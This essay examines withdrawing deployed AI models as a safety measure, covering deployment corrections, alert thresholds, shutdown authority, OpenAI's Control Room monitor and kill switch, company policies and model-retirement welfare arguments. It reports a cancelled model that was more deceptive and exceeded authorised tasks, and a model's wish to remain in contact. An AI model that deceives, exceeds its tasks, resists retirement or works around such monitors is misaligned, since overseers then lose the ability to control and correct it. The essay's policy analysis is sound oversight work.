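Storing a model's weights helps users who miss it and researchers who need to question it only if the company runs the model again. Whether storage helps the model itself is less clear, because that depends on how retirement would harm it. If the harm is the permanent loss of the model's character, storage prevents it. If the harm is the end of a particular conversation, storage is irrelevant, since conversations end all the time while a model is in service. If the harm is the loss of contact with people, only continued access would help. *A letter to Kyle Fish on the retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet*, addressed to a member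 of Anthropic's staff who works on model welfare, appeals to this last harm, reporting that the model often expressed a wish to remain in contact with humans.

*On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) argues that retirements are wrong because they close off options too early and cannot be fully reversed. The authors' group, Anima Labs, proposes that Anthropic let customers pay in advance for dedicated chips on Amazon's cloud, an arrangement it thinks would take little upkeep. The group also says that Sonnet 3.6 was still in high demand on the marketplace OpenRouter when Anthropic retired it, and that the retirement therefore saved no money. That demand weakens the case that the model's chips were sitting idle, but demand on one marketplace is little evidence of Anthropic's total costs.

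Publishing the weights would guarantee access, but Mowshowitz considers this an unreasonable demand because it would expose trade secrets. If the models' welfare matters, publication could also be bad for them, since anyone could run or alter them in any way. He favours continued access to major models, even if it is slower and more expensive. Anima Labs has offered to help set up a foundation that would look after retired models without revealing how they work. Anthropic would have to trust the foundation to protect the weights as well as Anthropic does.

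## What would withdrawal need to work as a safety measure?

Withdrawing a model reduces harm only if five conditions hold. Someone has to notice the harm. Someone with the power to remove the model has to have a reason to do so. The company has to be able to switch the model off quickly. The harm has to stop rather than continue on another model. And the people and businesses that depend on the model have to be able to cope without it. As an illustration, if each condition held independently in 80% of dangerous cases, all five would hold in only about a third of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In reality the conditions affect each other. For example, a company that expects a withdrawal to hurt its customers will probably hesitate longer.

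### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues set out an early plan for most of this in 2023. They call any restriction or withdrawal after release a "deployment correction", and they borrowed their procedure from teams that respond to computer break-ins. They argue that developers need such a plan because tests before release will miss some dangers and users may later find ways to make a model more capable, for instance by connecting it to other software.

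The milder corrections leave the model running. A developer can block particular users or allow only approved ones. It can also reduce how much text the model takes into account, stop customers from fine-tuning it, or remove its access to the web and other tools. Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to its servers, destroying the model, or keeping it offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

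Much of the plan is for developers to decide in advance what evidence should trigger each response, who may order it and what customers would use instead. One suggested trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to customers whose work affects people's safety, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

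*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same plan, but it comes from the same institute, so it doesn't show that the idea had spread. AI companies have since adopted several similar practices, though they may not have taken them from O'Brien and colleagues. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has a written plan for safety incidents and teams to investigate and contain them. Anthropic passes requests that Claude Fable's safeguards block to an older model, which is a small-scale version of the fallback O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

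### Noticing the harm

OpenAI cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear only after a consumer group had tested the toy and published the results. OpenAI has since extended its own checks, and by November 2026 it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

Monitoring on this scale produces many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of ten million conversations a day are dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day, staff would receive 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who face so many false alarms start to ignore alerts. They suggest that uncertain alerts should lead only to mild responses, such as filtering an answer, and that shutdown should require much stronger evidence.

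A company can also set a limit that stops access automatically, but it has to choose what to measure. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined emergencies, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the question. Software sends most of the requests, so people see only a tenth of the bad answers. Once customers mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, most of them automatically lose access. If that means 3% of all answers, access would not stop until 30% of answers were bad, even if people reported every bad answer they saw.

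Gradual harms are even harder to detect. O'Brien and colleagues say it is unclear how to assess a deployed model for effects that build up across society without an obvious incident. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is also hard to detect, because each conversation may look harmless on its own.

### Deciding to act

Character.AI could have closed open-ended chats to minors at any time, but did so only 13 months after the first lawsuit over a death. Conversation was its main product, so it lacked a strong enough incentive to act sooner.

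In other emergencies, the problem may be who has the authority to shut a model down. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production, and to Amazon, which lets customer-service staff pull a product after reports of defects. In the imagined emergency, the fault appears at one in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for approval. This is sensible if the danger is spreading quickly, but riskier if the evidence is ambiguous, because one employee's mistake could cut off millions of people.

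Contracts can weaken a company's incentive to withdraw a model. Some promise customers that a service will be available for a minimum share of the time, so each extra hour offline may cost the provider money. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, so that the company doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. They also suggest that AI companies insure each other, as shipowners do, so that they share some of the losses when one has to withdraw a model. This arrangement would need strict rules for membership and payment, or careful companies would pay for losses caused by others' carelessness.

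### Switching the model off

Anthropic cut off users' access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide less than five hours after receiving the US government's letter in June 2026. It probably spent part of that time deciding how to comply, so the switch-off itself may have taken less time.

OpenAI can stop its research models much more quickly. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A monitoring model checks the research model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job tries to run the model, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*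 (2026).

Control Room also stops every model it covers if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it. That is a good rule for research, which is all Control Room covers, because an unnecessary stop there wastes some computing time. In a public service, the same rule would turn a fault in the safety system into an outage for every customer. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its public services run on a more centralised system, where it can already take down a deployed model. The article doesn't give the time this takes.

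A model is harder to switch off when other companies hold its weights. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require such partners to carry out the developer's corrections. Without such a contract, a cloud company could keep selling the model after the developer had closed its own service.

### Stopping the harm, or moving it

When Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, volunteers' copies kept it in circulation. A hosted model leaves no copies behind, but its users can still move to a different model. The effect of a withdrawal therefore depends on how many of them do so and how harmful the other model is:

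share of harm prevented = 1 − *s* × *r*

Here *s* is the share of harmful use that moves elsewhere, and *r* is how much harm the same use causes on the model it moves to, relative to the withdrawn one. If half of a model's attackers give up and the others move to a model that is half as useful to them, the withdrawal prevents 75% of the harm. If all the attackers move to an equally useful model, it prevents none. Anthropic's tests suggest that the June shutdown of Fable was close to this second case for the one exploit in dispute, because other models could produce it too.

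A withdrawal can help even if every user moves to another model. In the clinicians' comparison, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. If all of GPT-4o's users had moved to that model and had the same conversations, *s* would be 1 and *r* would be between 0.48 and 0.61. This estimate of *r* is based on undesirable answers, which are only a rough guide to harm.

The formula can also give a negative result. If users move to a model with weaker safeguards, *r* is greater than 1 and the withdrawal may make matters worse. For example, some of GPT-4o's admirers tried to rebuild it through the API, where a home-made chatbot may lack ChatGPT's parental controls.

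Withdrawal therefore works best against a danger that only one model poses, and other models may later pose the same danger. O'Brien and colleagues worried that open-weight models would gain the same ability that had led a company to restrict its own model.

### Bearing the loss

Many Replika users were badly distressed when the app lost its erotic role-play in 2023. Withdrawal can also disrupt businesses, since most developers in one large sample switched models only after the old one had shut down. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could cost lives in some industries.

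One recommendation is for providers to keep a list of customers ranked by how much harm an interruption would do, and to contact the most critical ones first. Some providers would struggle to do this because they don't ask new developers what they plan to build, so they can't easily tell a hospital's software from a student's experiment.

Safety-critical customers could keep access to a model that is withdrawn from everyone else, or switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. For a few uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

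### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's rules are much stricter before a model's release than afterwards. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU law, a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". After release, OpenAI's response teams investigate incidents and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" them. The section on incidents doesn't mention withdrawing a model.

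The closest thing to a trigger for withdrawal is a requirement to write down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI does not commit to restricting or withdrawing the model if those conditions arise, although that would be the obvious next step.

The framework is also mainly about very large harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The deaths that people have linked to GPT-4o happened one or two at a time. OpenAI's strictest test wasn't written for such cases, but the company could still act on them because its separate incident plan covers a wider range of events.

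Most of OpenAI's newer safeguards also apply before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that companies should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but does not ask for the same before they continue to sell a model. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its rules, so they may change again (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

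Anthropic reviews its deployed models more regularly. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models, including an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. A model that stays in service for a year would appear in at least two reports. This schedule could reveal a slowly growing danger, but it is far too slow for responding to a new jailbreak.

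The policy doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide what to do. The firmest promise about released models is that Anthropic will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

Anthropic used to promise more. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. An earlier edition of the policy also had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which is missing from the July 2026 version.

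Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay development and deployment only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. In April it added that it might also pause in other cases. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. That wording could cover a model already in use, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

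Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, disagrees. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Anthropic's argument is stronger against pausing AI development than against withdrawing a released model. A company that withdraws one model gives up much less, because it can move customers to the previous model and continue its research.

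### Filters, restricted access and holding a model back

Withdrawal has three main alternatives.

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters | Everyone keeps the model | They block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones |
| Restricted access | Trusted users keep the model | The company has to know who its users are |
| Withdrawal | It ends all use of a hosted model | People who depend on the model lose it |
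| Not releasing the model | Nobody depends on it yet | The company has to judge it before seeing how the public uses it |

Filters are usually the best first response to misuse, because most customers never ask for anything dangerous. OpenAI planned to release its model Astra with stronger safeguards of this kind, even though it had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

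Four weeks later OpenAI made the opposite decision about a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release over safety concerns (*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, The Irish Times, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

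The kind of fault may explain the different decisions. A filter can look for requests to attack a computer system, but a model's own tendency to deceive people or exceed its instructions is much harder to filter out because it can appear during ordinary work. Restricting access to trusted customers wouldn't solve this, because the model could still behave this way when given honest instructions.

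Holding GPT-6.1 Astra back caused far fewer problems for OpenAI and its customers than withdrawing it would have. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra while they waited a few weeks for a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra and pulled it a month later, some customers would already have rewritten their prompts, tested their software and promised their own clients the new features. They would have had to undo that work at once, and OpenAI would have faced complaints and perhaps claims for refunds.

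OpenAI had still spent money on training the model and had to wait for the income. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. But an unreleased model has no users to campaign for its return or switch to a competitor.

Companies can't rely on this option alone, because tests before release miss some faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on hard problems for long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This was also a withdrawal, but it affected only OpenAI's own staff. Releasing a model to gradually larger groups gives a company more chances to find a fault while it can still remove the model without much disruption.

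### Is withdrawal becoming less realistic?

O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence to grow as more people used AI models and applied them to more sensitive work. They thought customers, shareholders and perhaps even regulators would then press a company to keep a faulty model running. Companies, researchers and British hospitals all lost access to Fable in June, which suggests that the prediction about dependence was right. If Fable had been in service for a year instead of three days, the disruption would probably have been far worse.

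Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in this argument because it excuses them from acting alone. The argument may still be right, since a company that pulls its best model for a month gives every customer a reason to try a rival's.

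Companies may lose fewer customers than they fear. Few open-source developers changed provider when they had to replace a retired model, but they could move to a newer model from the same company. A provider that withdrew its best model without an adequate substitute could lose many more customers.

The best argument for withdrawal as a safety measure is that a hosted model is easier to recall than any physical product. A carmaker has to find the owners of faulty cars, and a toymaker has to persuade parents to return a toy. An AI company can remove a model from all its users at once, however many there are, including those who ignore recall notices. It can also restore the model just as widely, which makes a precautionary withdrawal less wasteful than destroying a batch of medicine.

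But the ability to withdraw a product quickly matters only after a company decides to do it. Character.AI took more than a year to decide on a withdrawal it could have carried out in a day. Central hosting has made products easy to withdraw, but dependence on them and competition between companies have made the decision harder. It is hardest for a company's most capable model, which has no equal to replace it, and easier for a model whose predecessor is nearly as good.

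### Fallbacks and rehearsals

A fallback helps most if customers have tested it before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts require backup plans, especially for critical infrastructure. The fallback also needs to be free of the fault that prompted the withdrawal. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, but by its chief executive's account, the restored version was still too sycophantic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company may also need to pull earlier versions until it has checked them. A different model, or one from another company, is less likely to have the same fault.

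Frequent retirements make it harder to fall back on an older model. A company that retires its models after a year has fewer old ones available, and the retired ones are no longer running on any chips. It could keep one older, well-understood model in service for emergencies, but a few spare copies could not handle all the traffic from a popular model. The company would have to reserve a lot of idle capacity or decide in advance which customers to serve first.

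O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to practise responding to the most likely and most damaging incidents. A provider could extend this to its customers by switching a model off for ten minutes at an announced time. Customers whose software failed would learn from only a short interruption that they had no working fallback. Hospitals and similar users could run the test on a copy of their system instead. The provider would learn how long the switch-off takes and whether its cloud partners follow the order.

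Rehearsals can't remove the fear of losing customers to rivals, so the companies would also need shared rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for collective action by AI developers and for government measures that "shift incentives". In December, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of ability, but it left the exact levels open. That proposal concerns building more capable models, but a similar agreement on released models could require all companies whose models have the same dangerous fault to restrict them at the same time, so that none gains customers by waiting.
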